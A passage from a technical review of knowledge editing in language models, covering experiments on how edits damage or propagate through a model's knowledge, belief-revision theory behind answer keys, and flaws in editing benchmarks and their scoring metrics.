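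The rules follow from the shape of the world. If entity 7 is one step clockwise from entity 4, then 4 is one step anticlockwise from 7. Two single steps clockwise lead to the same place as one double step. Nishi and colleagues generated training text by walking at random from entity to entity, and left out one fact from many of the pairs that express the same link in opposite directions. They also held out some combinations of two relations. A transformer with only two layers learned the world well, as its accuracy before editing shows (in per cent):

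| Type of question | Ring I | Ring II | Ring III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the training text | 98.3 | 93.7 | 99.4 |
| Held-out facts inferred from the opposite direction | 98.2 | 94.0 | 99.4 |
| Held-out combinations of two relations | 88.2 | 79.3 | 93.5 |

The model did almost as well on the missing facts as on the ones in its training data, which memorisation cannot explain. Its internal states also reflected the structure of the world. When Nishi and colleagues projected the states for all the entities into a few dimensions, the entities formed a loop in the same order as the ring.

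Next they edited single facts with ROME. Some of the edits corrected facts that the model had got wrong. These corrections lowered accuracy by about 22 percentage points on basic facts and inverse facts, and by 30 to 32 points on combinations. Accuracy should have stayed the same or improved slightly, because a successful correction brings the model closer to the true ring. The losses were about as large on the two rings that the edit did not concern.

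Other edits were counterfactual and replaced a correct neighbour with an entity one to four steps away from it on the ring. The editing methods could use facts from a second ring to limit side effects. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on basic facts from the third ring, which played no part in the edit. PMET and AlphaEdit are later locate-then-edit methods.

| Method | Correction | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
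|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.8 | 1.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| MEMIT | 6.5 | 1.2 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 3.8 | 0.9 | 47.5 | 59.6 | 66.1 |
| PMET | 2.0 | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 52.7 |

Moving a neighbour by one step did almost no harm, but moving it by two steps with ROME destroyed most of what the model knew about a ring whose order is unrelated to the edited one's. The newer methods did less damage, particularly when correcting a mistake, but none was safe beyond one step.

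### Representation shattering

Nishi and colleagues attribute the damage to what they call representation shattering: to insert the new fact, the edit distorts the layout in which the model keeps its entities, and so spoils every answer that depends on that layout. They measure the distortion by computing the distance between the internal states of every pair of entities, before and after the edit. If *D*₀ is the table of distances before the edit and *D*\* the table after it, the distortion is

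*R* = ‖*D*\* − *D*₀‖ / ‖*D*₀‖,

where ‖…‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *R* is 0 if no distance changes and 1 if every distance doubles.

For corrections with ROME, *R* was closely correlated with the loss of accuracy (*r*² = 0.905). For counterfactual edits, the average *R* on the third ring rose from 1.8 at one step to 21.9 at two and 28.7 at four. Nishi and colleagues chose the size of the move themselves, which they argue comes close to intervening on the layout directly. They see this as compelling evidence, but not proof, that shattering causes the damage.

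*R* is a fairly crude measure. An edit that stretched the whole ring evenly would raise *R* without changing the ring's shape. Unless the printed values are percentages, the 1.8 at one step means that the distances changed by more than their original size while accuracy barely fell. Distortion clearly accompanies the damage, but *R* does not capture what determines its severity, and it tracks the damage less well when we compare methods. After a four-step edit, MEMIT's distortion was about a quarter of ROME's (7.7 against 28.7), but its loss of accuracy was nearly as large. Between three and four steps, MEMIT's distortion fell slightly while its loss grew from 64.0 to 70.3 points.

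Something similar happens in pretrained models. Llama 3 8B Instruct arranges the months of the year in a ring. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to make 36 false edits to it, such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of August". As the new answers got further from the right ones, the ring deformed more and the model's score on a general reasoning benchmark fell gradually. The ring also deformed in Mamba 2.8B, which is not a transformer, but they could not run the benchmark on it because it had not been trained to follow instructions.

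A test with cities and countries gave weaker support. Nishi and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to move each of 25 European cities to another country. Moving a city to the country furthest away in the model's internal layout caused, on average, only 15% more distortion than moving it to the nearest one. None of these checks on pretrained models tested whether the right conclusions followed from the edits.

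### An edit that leaves no consistent ring

The ring-world experiment cannot show whether the right conclusions followed from a counterfactual edit, because such an edit has no definite consequences there. Suppose part of a ring runs 1, 2, 3, 4 clockwise, and an edit makes 3 the clockwise neighbour of 1. If nothing else changes, both 1 and 2 come immediately before 3, which is impossible on a ring. Swapping 2 and 3 would fix this, and so would removing 2 from the ring. The clockwise neighbour of 3 would be 2 after the swap but 4 after the removal. The edit gives no reason to prefer either repair, so the facts around it have no single correct answer to test against.

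This does not explain the losses, however. A ring has 16,384 basic facts, and swapping two entities changes at most 32 of them, or 0.2%, which is far too few to account for a loss of 78 points. The other two rings need no repair, and a correction has a clear target, the original ring. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence about damage to other facts (Cons.NS and Cons.U in DepEdit's terms) but very little evidence about whether implications update (Upd.I).

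Hase and colleagues' edits spread too little, leaving the conclusions unchanged, while Nishi and colleagues' edits spread much too far. Only Nishi and colleagues had established that their model could draw conclusions before the edit, so we can attribute the loss of that ability to the edit only in their study.

Model size may explain part of the difference, since both studies used rank-one changes. Hase and colleagues' model represents each token with 512 numbers, while Nishi and colleagues' uses 24. When 24 dimensions have to hold three rings, a change in one direction is very likely to disturb other facts. Structure may also matter, because the facts in the ring world depend on one another far more tightly. Neither study varied size and structure separately.

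### Models in which edits do spread

A third experiment tests whether a model can infer facts left out of its training text, and also makes edits that have definite consequences. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers with 206 million weights on 1,000 invented families of ten people. For half of the families, the text included every relation between spouses, siblings, parents and children. For the other half, it omitted who was whose father or mother, but a model could infer this from the remaining facts. For example, if a boy is a woman's son, her husband is the boy's father.

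Kim and colleagues trained 27 models, varying the random starting point and the weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. All 27 learned the training text perfectly. The models trained with little weight decay failed on the missing parents. With more weight decay, some models got nearly all of them right, while others still failed.

Each edit then gave a woman a new husband, who should now have her as his wife and be the father of her children. All the models learned the new fact almost perfectly, whether or not they had inferred the missing parents earlier. Those that had inferred them also updated most of the related facts, while the others updated almost none. The models that generalised also preserved unrelated facts better, so editing a model that has learned the rules does not have to damage its other knowledge.

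This result is also relevant to the 1% in Hase and colleagues' experiment. Kim and colleagues edited only families from the first half, whose text had stated all the conclusions. The successful models had therefore been trained repeatedly on who the children's father was, and they still changed the answer when the mother's husband changed. A model can still update a conclusion that appeared in its training text, provided that it has also learned how the facts are related.

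What the successful models had in common was a particular way of storing relations. Kim and colleagues found that they could represent each relation *r* by a matrix *M*ᵣ and score a pair of people by

*f*ᵣ(*s*, *o*) = *s*ᵀ *M*ᵣ *o*,

where *s* and *o* are the model's internal states for the two names. In the middle layers of a successful model, the highest score picked out the right person over 95% of the time, compared with about a third by chance. Swapping the rows and columns of the matrix for "husband" gave a matrix that worked for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave one that worked for "father". Across models, the accuracy of this description predicted how well edits spread (*R*² = 0.939), although the figure uses the best of twelve possible layers for each model, and a correlation of this kind can owe much to the gap between models that succeed and models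 that fail.

The edits are also a little strange. The new husband always comes from the same family of ten, so he may be the woman's father, brother or son, and he may already have a wife. In the real world, a remarriage would not change who fathered the children. The answer key is right only because a mother's husband is always the father in the training world.

A model that has learned a rule may not apply it to edited facts. He and colleagues' models from the previous section had learned to chain facts but could not readily use a new fact as the second premise. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) therefore tests the two abilities separately, in the same kind of invented world. It concludes that models learn to combine facts if they can access the same store of facts repeatedly, while whether an edit spreads depends on a memory whose entries the model can address.

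*Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) offers a mathematical reason to expect such a gap: a network can give logically consistent answers with its current weights and lose that consistency after a small change to them. For consistency to survive such changes in general, the network's internal representation has to meet strict geometric conditions, which inspecting the unedited network does not reveal. The proof covers only changes small enough to treat as linear, and an edit that makes a false answer the most probable one may well be larger.

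### How much can small models tell us?

Results from small models can depend heavily on details of the set-up. *Behemoth* (2026), a framework for testing edits on fully artificial data, reports that small changes to the data or training settings can greatly alter how an edit changes the weights and what effects it has. Kim and colleagues' models were also sensitive, since models with the same data and weight decay could end up on opposite sides. Hase and colleagues tested a single trained model, so their 1% might have changed with a different weight decay setting.

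The artificial languages also leave out much of what makes editing difficult. Hase and colleagues' language has no paraphrases, and Betz and Richardson's has only one kind of statement. In the ring world, every entity has the same relations, which makes a compact internal layout unusually useful. Real knowledge is less regular, and a large model may store different parts of it in different ways.

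A success in a small model is easier to generalise from than a failure. Kim and colleagues show that a transformer can learn rules in a way that keeps edits consistent with them, and a larger transformer should not lose that capacity. The failures could come from too few dimensions, too little training or training text that rewarded memorisation. But the successful models learned from text that listed the complete family relations of 500 families, each in 1,000 different orders, and ordinary text is never that thorough. Kim and colleagues have not checked whether large pretrained models contain the same structure.

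## How do we know what should follow from an edit?

Outside such artificial worlds, someone has to decide what an edit should change, and a score means little if that decision was wrong. When a model answers "USA" and the answer key has "UK", the key may be wrong. Philosophers and database researchers studied this problem long before anyone edited a language model, and they never agreed on a single method for finding the right answer.

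### What belief revision requires

The classical theory of belief revision, published in 1985, is called AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. A person can add a sentence that conflicts with nothing in the set (expansion), give one up (contraction), or accept one that contradicts earlier beliefs while keeping the set consistent (revision). Revising by a sentence *x* amounts to giving up not-*x* and then adding *x*. The first step is the hard one because several beliefs may together imply not-*x*, and giving up any one of them would be enough. The usual advice is to drop the beliefs that explain and inform the least, but Hase and colleagues point out that there is no generally accepted standard for choosing them.

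The AGM postulates limit the possible results of a revision but don't determine a single one. In an extreme example from Dalal (1988), *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, someone who responds to a contradiction by forgetting everything except the new sentence and its consequences satisfies all seven revision postulates the paper lists. Dalal therefore proposed further principles, and Li and colleagues based their two requirements on three of them.

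| Dalal's principle | What it requires | Counterpart in DepEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of representation | The revised knowledge has the same form as the old | None |
| Irrelevance of syntax | The result does not depend on how the old or new knowledge is worded | Specificity |
| Maintenance of consistency | Consistent knowledge and consistent new information give a consistent result | None |
| Primacy of new information | The new information is true in the revised knowledge | Implication awareness |
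| Persistence of prior knowledge | As much old knowledge as possible survives | Specificity |
| Fairness | If several results satisfy the other principles, none is picked arbitrarily | None |

The mapping to specificity works well, but primacy does not map well to implication awareness, because it requires only that the new fact hold. If the new fact is that Franklin is from London, a knowledge base that contains it satisfies primacy, whatever it contains about his country. So does someone who forgets everything except the new fact, even though they no longer know which country London is in.

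"UK" follows only because the rule and the fact that London is in the UK both survived the edit, as persistence requires. Consistency requires removing "USA". Dalal's theory needs no separate principle for consequences, since a knowledge base contains whatever its sentences imply. So Upd.S is the score that measures primacy, and a low Upd.I doesn't mean that an editing method gave the new information too little weight. Li and colleagues read primacy more broadly, as covering everything the new information implies by any logical operation.

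### Editing a conclusion instead of a premise

Suppose the edit changes the conclusion, so that Franklin is now from the UK. He can't also be from New York City if New York City is in the USA and the rule holds. We have to reject one of these three premises, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

Dalal's method makes the smallest change it can. It treats each basic statement as true or false and finds the situations that fit the new information with the fewest statements switched. If several tie, it keeps them all, and the revised beliefs include only what is true in every one. A user can also protect a statement so that the revision must keep it.

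For simplicity, suppose there are only two cities and two countries. If the rule isn't protected, the smallest change is to switch only Franklin's country, which breaks the rule. Protecting the rule means changing at least two answers, and there are two ways to do it. The table also shows the original edit, which moved Franklin to London.

| | Franklin's city | New York City's country | London's country | Franklin's country |
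|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | New York City | USA | UK | USA |
| Edit: Franklin is from the UK | **London** | USA | UK | **UK** |
| or | New York City | **UK** | UK | **UK** |
| Edit: Franklin is from London | **London** | USA | UK | **UK** |
| or | **London** | USA | **USA** | **USA** |

After the first edit, we can conclude only that either Franklin is from London or New York City is in the UK. If there were more cities to choose from, we wouldn't know which one he was from even if we knew he was not from New York.

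The last two rows also tie, which is more surprising because DepEdit uses this kind of edit. Moving London to the USA changes no more answers than making Franklin British. The answer key has only "UK" because it is based on the assumption that London's country is fixed and Franklin's country is derived. Most people would assume the same, but the assumption has to come from outside Dalal's principles. Under irrelevance of syntax, it makes no difference whether a knowledge base lists Franklin's country or merely implies it, so the theory provides no reason to give up Franklin's country before London's.

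Li and colleagues avoid the first kind of tie by editing only premises. When the rule and the other premises stay fixed, every changed implication has one right answer. But this means DepEdit never tests whether a model reasons backwards from a changed conclusion. People often learn a conclusion first, such as someone's new nationality, and have to work out what else must have changed. DepEdit also doesn't test what happens when a user withdraws a rule, or when an edit contradicts one.

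Exact-match scoring doesn't work for a question with two acceptable answers, but a tester could check whether the answers to related questions fit together. After an edit that makes Franklin British, the tester would ask for his city and that city's country, and accept any combination that fits the rule. "New York City" and "USA" would fail because Franklin would then be British but from an American city.

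### Correcting a mistake or recording a change

What follows from an edit also depends on the reason for it. *A glance at revision and updating in knowledge bases* (Sombé, 1994) follows Katsuno and Mendelzon in distinguishing a change of belief about an unchanged world from a change in the world. The AGM postulates apply to the first, and Katsuno and Mendelzon wrote a different set for the second.

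An edit that changes where Franklin is from, replacing New York City with London, could correct a mistake, in which case he was never from New York City, or record a move, in which case he used to be from there. Li and colleagues introduce implication awareness with an edit that replaces Steve Jobs with Tim Cook as head of Apple, after which Cook's employer should be Apple. This edit records a change in the world, so it should remain true that Jobs once worked at Apple. If it had corrected an error about who ran the company, it would have removed a reason to believe that Jobs ever worked there.

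Existing editing methods do badly at preserving facts about the past. In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark, ATOKE, from 8,820 chains of dated facts, such as the successive presidents of the United States. They took the facts from YAGO, a knowledge base drawn largely from Wikipedia, and kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall at least one fact. Each edit updated the model to the next fact in the chain, with its dates. They then asked the model about both the new fact and the old one. After an edit from Obama to Trump, for example, they asked who was president from 2009 to 2017.

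| Method | New fact | Old fact, with dates in the question | Old fact, asked for as "the previous" one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 80.5% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| ROME | 99.99% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| MEMIT | 99.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

ROME's edits scored almost perfectly on the usual measures, but the edited model could hardly ever answer questions about the past. After several edits in a row, it correctly answered only 0.26% of the questions about earlier facts. The results don't include unedited GPT-J, so it is unclear how many of the dated questions it could have answered. But it had recalled the old facts themselves, so the edits probably caused much of the failure.

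Yin and colleagues also edited in the old fact with its dates alongside the new one, and trained the model on the dates themselves. This raised ROME's score on dated questions about the old fact to 20.3% and MEMIT's to 30.3%, but MEMIT's score on the new fact dropped to 86.4%. Even 30.3% is a modest score on facts that the researchers had just edited into the model.

DepEdit's questions, such as "Which city was Franklin from?", contain no dates. A model that treated the edit as a move and answered "New York City", where Franklin used to live, would be marked wrong. ATOKE shows that this was probably rare with the editing methods of 2023, because they preserved so little of a model's knowledge of the past. It could matter more for a model that keeps a record of when facts were true.

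### When the right answer is unclear

Hase and colleagues list twelve problems with knowledge editing, and several of them concern the answer key.

The right conclusion to draw from new information depends on background beliefs, as the raven paradox illustrates. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black, which seems absurd. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects remain unseen. If the apple was the last one and every raven so far was black, it proves the claim. If there are billions more, it is almost no evidence. Two people who disagree about how many objects remain can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same observation.

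Similarly, if a model takes "London" to mean the city in Ontario, the conclusion that Franklin is from Canada would be consistent with that reading. The establish phase records the model's answer about London's country, which helps a tester check whether a wrong conclusion follows from the model's own premises. DepEdit's scores don't use the record in this way. Upd.I compares the conclusion with the key even if the model has a different premise.

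Another problem is that an edit may be compatible with many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Even learning that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't tell us the new address. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the world most similar to the actual one, but for many cases, including the two ties in the Franklin table, nobody can say which world that is. The consequences of editing a core belief are even harder to trace. If the moon were made of cheese, we could hardly begin to list what else would have to be different.

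Edits also come without context. "The Space Needle is in London" might mean that workers moved it, that a map was wrong, or that someone is lying. A person would ask who said so and why, and might refuse to believe it. In the usual tests, the model is given only the sentence and is supposed to accept it completely.

Finally, many facts only make others more or less likely. It takes an expert to estimate how likely a newly discovered animal with a backbone is to be venomous. If annotators split into two camps, their average estimate doesn't represent either camp's view. Some questions have no precise answer. For example, Hase and colleagues found the claim "Los Angeles is known for its food" labeled "false" in zsRE, the source of DepEdit's questions.

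DepEdit has this weakness too, since some of its rules are only "likely to be true". An exact-match key works as long as the rule's conclusion is also the most probable answer in that case, but it marks a correct answer wrong when the model has learned of an exception. For example, the rule that a character's creator wrote the novels in which the character appears implies that Arthur Conan Doyle wrote *The House of Silk*, but that Sherlock Holmes novel is by Anthony Horowitz.

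All this probably didn't lower the scores in the first experiments by much, since BART reached most of the answers in the key once it had the premises in its prompt. Disputable rules might therefore explain why a good method scores below 100%, but not why fine-tuned GPT-2 XL got so few answers right.

### Three replies

The simplest way to know what should follow from an edit is to stipulate the rule, as Li and colleagues do. This makes the answer key correct by definition, but only for a model that has received and accepted the rule. Otherwise the test measures whether the model's answers happen to match the annotators' opinion. Est.I offers a partial check, because if a model didn't draw the rule's conclusions before the edits, there is no evidence that it accepted the rule.

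A tester can instead use probabilities, as Hase and colleagues did with their Bayesian answer key. This requires known frequencies, which are available in an artificial world but mostly missing for ordinary knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to DepEdit's rules and facts, but someone would still have to estimate them.

The remaining option is to state what the edit leaves fixed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, call the old beliefs that stay fixed the deduction anchor. Let *K* be the old beliefs, *E* the edit and *A* the anchor, and let Cn(*X*) stand for everything that follows from *X*. The editor first discards each old belief that the anchor and the edit together refute:

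*D* = {*p* ∈ *K* : not-*p* ∈ Cn(*A* ∪ *E*)}.

The revised beliefs are then everything that follows from the edit and the beliefs that remain:

*K*′ = Cn((*K* \ *D*) ∪ *E*).

In the Franklin example, we assume that a person has only one city and one country. The old beliefs are his city, his country, the countries of New York City and London, and the rule. If the anchor contains the rule and London's country, then changing his city to London contradicts both "Franklin is from New York City" and "Franklin is from the USA". Those two beliefs are dropped, the others are kept, and "Franklin is from the UK" follows. If the edit instead changes the conclusion, Franklin's country, and the anchor contains the rule and New York City's country, then the belief about his city has to be dropped.

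If the anchor is empty, the edit refutes only the belief that Franklin is from New York City. The belief that he is American remains, but so do the rule and the belief about which country London is in, which together with the edit imply that he is British. The revised beliefs therefore contain a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Liu and colleagues call this knowledge explosion and prove that it happens whenever the remaining beliefs imply some statement *k* while the anchor and the edit imply not-*k*.

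In the proof, *k* is in *K*′ because it follows from beliefs that survived. Not-*k* is also in *K*′ because it follows from the anchor and the edit, and every other sentence follows from this contradiction. But the argument for not-*k* assumes that the whole anchor survived, which is true only if the anchor is consistent with the edit.

This gap matters for one of the two assumptions that the paper criticises, which is that the anchor should contain every old belief that the edit doesn't refute by itself. For Franklin, that anchor would include the rule, London's country and his American nationality, which together contradict the edit. Anything then follows from the anchor and the edit, including the denial of every old belief, so the formula discards all of *K* and leaves only the edit and its consequences. By Liu and colleagues' own formula, this is the opposite of explosion, though they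 present it as another case of it. It matches Dalal's example of the person who forgets everything.

The theorem also applies more widely than its use in the paper suggests. Liu and colleagues assume that *K* contains all its logical consequences. Before the edit, *K* contains "Franklin is not from London", so it must also contain "Franklin is not from London, or it rained in Paris on 1 May 1900" and "Franklin is not from London, or it did not rain in Paris on 1 May 1900". Our anchor has nothing to do with the weather, so it refutes neither sentence and both remain. Together with "Franklin is from London", they imply that it both rained and did not rain in Paris that day.

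So under this definition, a short, sensible anchor always leads to an explosion. The only anchors that avoid this are those that, together with the edit, settle every question. Liu and colleagues prove that a suitable anchor exists, by going through the old beliefs in order and keeping each one that is consistent with the edit and the beliefs already kept. But the result depends on the order. Franklin becomes British if London's country comes before his. With the opposite order, the revised beliefs may no longer place London in the UK. Dalal's fairness principle rules out such arbitrary choices.

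The idea of an anchor still works despite these problems if we apply the formula to a list of facts, as in the Franklin example, and not to everything the list implies. A DepEdit knowledge set is such a list, and the rule and the unedited premises in effect serve as the anchor in its answer key.

### Describing the event behind an edit

A language model's beliefs are not a logically closed set, so the theorem does not apply directly. Liu and colleagues predicted that a model would become less certain instead, since it can't give two conflicting answers probabilities near 1. They put statements such as "A is located near B" in the prompt, where A and B were cities in different countries, and asked which country A was in. The models' highest answer probability fell. This fits the prediction, but a sensible reader might also become less certain, because the statement leaves A's country in doubt.

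To fix this, they replace the bare fact with a description of an event. They used GPT-3.5 to remove about 7,000 CounterFact edits that could not happen in future and to write events for the other 15,157. In one event, the musician Toko Yasuda plays the violin professionally until 2023, takes up the piano in 2024 and prepares for a solo concert in 2025. The dates make clear that this is a change in the world, so the violin remains part of her past. Each event in the test has five questions, including one that the description doesn't answer, such as how many hours a day she practised. The right response to that question is "I don't know".

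Llama 2 7B Chat was more certain of its answers when its prompt contained the event than when it contained only the fact. This held for questions written from the bare facts as well as for those GPT-3.5 had written from the events, where it was to be expected. Changing the weights was less effective than putting the event in the prompt. On an automatic measure of consistency with the edit, the unedited model scored 0.347 on the answerable questions, and putting the event in the prompt raised this to 0.739. ROME, given the event as a series of triples, scored 0.344. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that the model had written about the event gave 0.523, but the fine-tuned model recognised only 32% of the unanswerable questions.

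However, the event descriptions never list what stays fixed, so a reader has to infer it. GPT-3.5 wrote both the events and the answers for this benchmark, so the answer key is one language model's judgement of what follows.

### Faults in a real answer key

An answer key can be wrong even when each edit has clear consequences, because edits can interact. In MQuAKE, each multi-step question comes with its own edits, and the key gives the answer that those edits produce. But testers often load the edits for many questions into a model at once. *DeepEdit* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that edits for other questions had made 998 of the key's answers wrong in the widely used subset of 3,000 questions.

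One question asks who created the official language of the city where the games company Housemarque has its headquarters. The city is Helsinki, and an edit makes William Shakespeare the creator of Finnish, so the answer key lists "Shakespeare". But an edit for another question changes Helsinki's official language to Black Speech, which J. R. R. Tolkien invented. With both edits in place, the right answer is "Tolkien". Because of conflicts like this, a method that handled every edit perfectly could score no more than about 67% on the full set. Wang and colleagues removed the affected questions, which left 2,002.

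Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) confirmed the count of 998 in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* and found further faults. If a tester edits the facts for only 100 of the 3,000 questions but asks all of them, those edits spoil the answers to 2,013 of the others. In a second part of MQuAKE, which covers real changes over time, editing the facts for 100 questions spoils the answers to 1,421 of 1,868. Most published results avoid this fault because they cover only the edited questions, but they can't show whether a method damages the rest. In another 672 cases, every wording of the question leaves out a step. One question should ask for the religion of Albert Mohler's employer but asks only for Mohler's own, so an edit to his employer does not affect the answer.

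The repair rewrites the incomplete questions and, for each question, hides any edits that clash with its answer. Hiding edits works only for methods that store them in a memory, so for methods that change weights, Zhong and colleagues also made a set of 6,334 questions without clashes. To see how much each fault mattered, they tested GWalk, their own memory-based method, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table shows its percentage accuracy on all 3,000 questions.

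| Faults repaired | 100 questions edited | 1,000 edited | 3,000 edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 42.7 | 39.6 |
| Clashes between edited questions | 46.8 | 53.3 | 71.4 |
| Edits that spoil unedited questions | 71.2 | 61.7 | 39.9 |
| Incomplete questions | 49.3 | 47.2 | 45.1 |
| All of these | 76.8 | 75.0 | 71.5 |

The model and method stayed the same, so at least 30 points of apparent failure came from the benchmark. DepEdit guards against such clashes by giving each copy of the model edits from only one knowledge set and accounting for all of those edits in the answer key.

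It is harder to say whether the repairs change which methods look best, because Zhong and colleagues report scores before and after the repairs for only two methods, GWalk and the older MeLLo, both on Vicuna 7B. With 1,000 of the 3,000 questions edited, GWalk rose from 36.1% to 57.4%, while MeLLo stayed at about 14%. On the questions about real changes, MeLLo gained more, rising from 30.8% to 44.4% while GWalk rose from 46.4% to 54.9%. The faults had hidden much of GWalk's lead in the first comparison and exaggerated it in the second, but GWalk scored higher than MeLLo every time.

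## How can the scores mislead?

A test can give a misleading score even when its answer key has no errors, because the score also depends on what the tester compares each answer with, how the model produces the answer, and which questions are in the test. Most of the common faults make editing methods look better than they are.

### Methods that change nothing

A model that never changes its answers, even the wrong ones, gets 100% on DepEdit's consistency scores. Some real editing methods come close to leaving the model unchanged. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, made 1,000 edits in a row to each of three models. With GRACE, which keeps its edits in an attached memory, the models scored 100% on unrelated questions but answered only about 2% of the edited questions correctly.

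Averaging the scores can make an unedited model look better than an edited one. Li and colleagues report two update scores and three consistency scores for each method on GPT-2 XL. These five scores average 60.0% for the unedited model, which is higher than the averages for fine-tuning (53.0%) and MEND (57.1%), though lower than the average for MEMIT (66.4%).

Meng and colleagues combine their scores for edited questions, paraphrases and neighbouring facts with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the scores is zero. A method that changes nothing therefore scores zero, but the mean doesn't show whether the edits that worked also left other facts alone. Suppose three methods make 100 edits each, and every edit has one implication that should change and one related fact that should not.

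| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication updated | 0 | 60 | 45 |
| Related fact preserved | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Average of the two | 50 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 48 | 47.4 |
| Both on the same edit | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Method A does nothing, yet it has the best preservation score and ties for the best average. Every edit by method B either fails or damages the related fact, yet B has the highest harmonic mean. Only method C ever does what an edit should do. A joint score makes this visible by counting an edit as a success only if it passes both checks:

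Joint = (1/*n*) Σ 1[implication *i* updated] × 1[related fact *i* preserved].

The joint score can't be higher than either of its two parts. Fine-tuned GPT-2 XL got 9.7% of the changed implications right, so it could not have scored more than 9.7% on a joint test of the same implications. The test also gets harder to pass as the tester adds related facts. If each of ten facts has an independent 90% chance of surviving an edit, all ten survive only 35% of the time. So joint scores are comparable only between tests with the same number of checks per edit.

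Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, show why comparing answers with a key to avoid rewarding preserved mistakes causes worse problems. Before editing Llama 3 8B Instruct, they asked it 2,000 control questions from zsRE (questions whose answers an edit should not change). Another language model judged that only about 33% of Llama's answers agreed with the dataset's. Damage to the remaining answers can hardly lower the score, because they were already wrong.

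Editing can even raise such a score. After 2,000 edits with a method called AdaEdit, the share of control questions on which the model matched the dataset's answer exactly rose from 0.2% to 10.0%, the best result of ten methods. But the model's most probable first token was the same as before editing on only 13.8% of the questions. Perhaps the model had learned the short style of zsRE's answers from the edits. It is better to compare the model's answers with its own earlier ones, and a tester can report separately how many right and how many wrong answers stayed the same.

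Liu and colleagues propose a finer version of that comparison. They take the *k* most probable next tokens after a question, before and after editing, and compute the share that the two lists have in common:

overlap = |*S*ₖ(before) ∩ *S*ₖ(after)| / *k*.

In one test, researchers varied the weight that MEMIT gives to preserving old facts by a factor of 10,000. The usual CounterFact measure, which checks only whether the old answer remains more probable than the new one, ranged from 87.1% to 89.7%, while the overlap for the single most probable token ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%. The new measures also ranked the ten methods similarly on CounterFact and zsRE, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.10 for the usual measures.

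However, the overlap covers only the start of an answer, and it still favours methods that change little. On CounterFact, WISE, another memory-based method, had the highest overlap (97.7%) but gave the new answer to only 18.0% of the edited questions, compared with 7.6% for the unedited model. MEMIT's overlap was 76.8%, but it succeeded on 97.4% of its edits.

### Answers the model already had

A model that gives the right answer after an edit may have been able to give it before. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, tested Llama 2 7B on three common datasets before and after editing. FT-L is a form of fine-tuning that limits how much the weights can change.

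| | zsRE | WikiData-recent | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 37.5% | 47.4% | 61.4% |
| After FT-L | 53.8% | 56.3% | 66.7% |
| After ROME | 96.9% | 97.4% | 95.9% |

FT-L's success rate of two thirds on the WikiBio questions is misleading, because the model scored only about five points lower without it.

To avoid this, Huang and colleagues built HalluEditBench, which contains only errors that a model has actually made. They collected 143,557 facts from Wikidata, dropped those whose questions had several right answers, and asked three models about the rest. This gave them between 12,619 and 14,366 wrong answers per model, from which they sampled about 2,000 to correct. Every model therefore starts at 0% on the edited questions. A fine-tuning variant called FT-M, which had scored at least 99.98% on the three older datasets, corrected only around 60% of the errors made by Llama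 2 7B and Mistral 7B. (The questions are different too, so the check for prior knowledge may not explain the whole drop.)

The check covers only the question the tester asked. In other formats, such as yes-or-no or multiple choice, the models sometimes gave the right answer before any edit. They also answered some questions of two to six steps correctly despite getting the single fact wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised those answers. Most editing methods made the models score lower on the multi-step questions than they had before editing. A tester who looked only at the final scores would have missed this drop.

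Filtering also makes comparisons harder, because each model is scored on its own set of questions. The original RippleEdits evaluation keeps only questions for which the edit worked and the model knew the other facts it needed. *PropMEND* drops that filter so that every method answers the same questions, even though some will be impossible for the model.

The establish phase solves part of this problem by recording the model's answers before the edits, and counterfactual edits make recall from pretraining unlikely. But Upd.I still counts implications for which the model had already given the answer that the update later made correct. Unedited BART gave the new answer to 7.2% of the changed implications, more than the 6.5% it got right after fine-tuning, and random guessing did better than both. MEND's 11.0% looks much less impressive next to these figures. Before the update, a tester could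 compare the established answers with the new key and score only the questions on which they differ.

The record also doesn't show where an established answer came from. Fine-tuned BART answered 17.8% of the original implications correctly in the establish phase, but it answered 11.6% of them correctly without any teaching. So at most about a third of its score is a net gain from the facts it had just learned.

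### Supplying the correct answer during the test

Many tests of editing use teacher forcing. The tester supplies the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether the model would have predicted each next token, rather than letting the model write its answer freely. Teacher forcing is normal in training, but in a test it shows the model most of the answer.

Suppose the right answer is "New York City", with one token per word, and the model would have answered "Boston". It gets the first token wrong. The tester then supplies "New", and the model predicts "York". When the tester supplies "New York", the model predicts "City". The model scores 67% for a wrong answer because it matched two of the three tokens.

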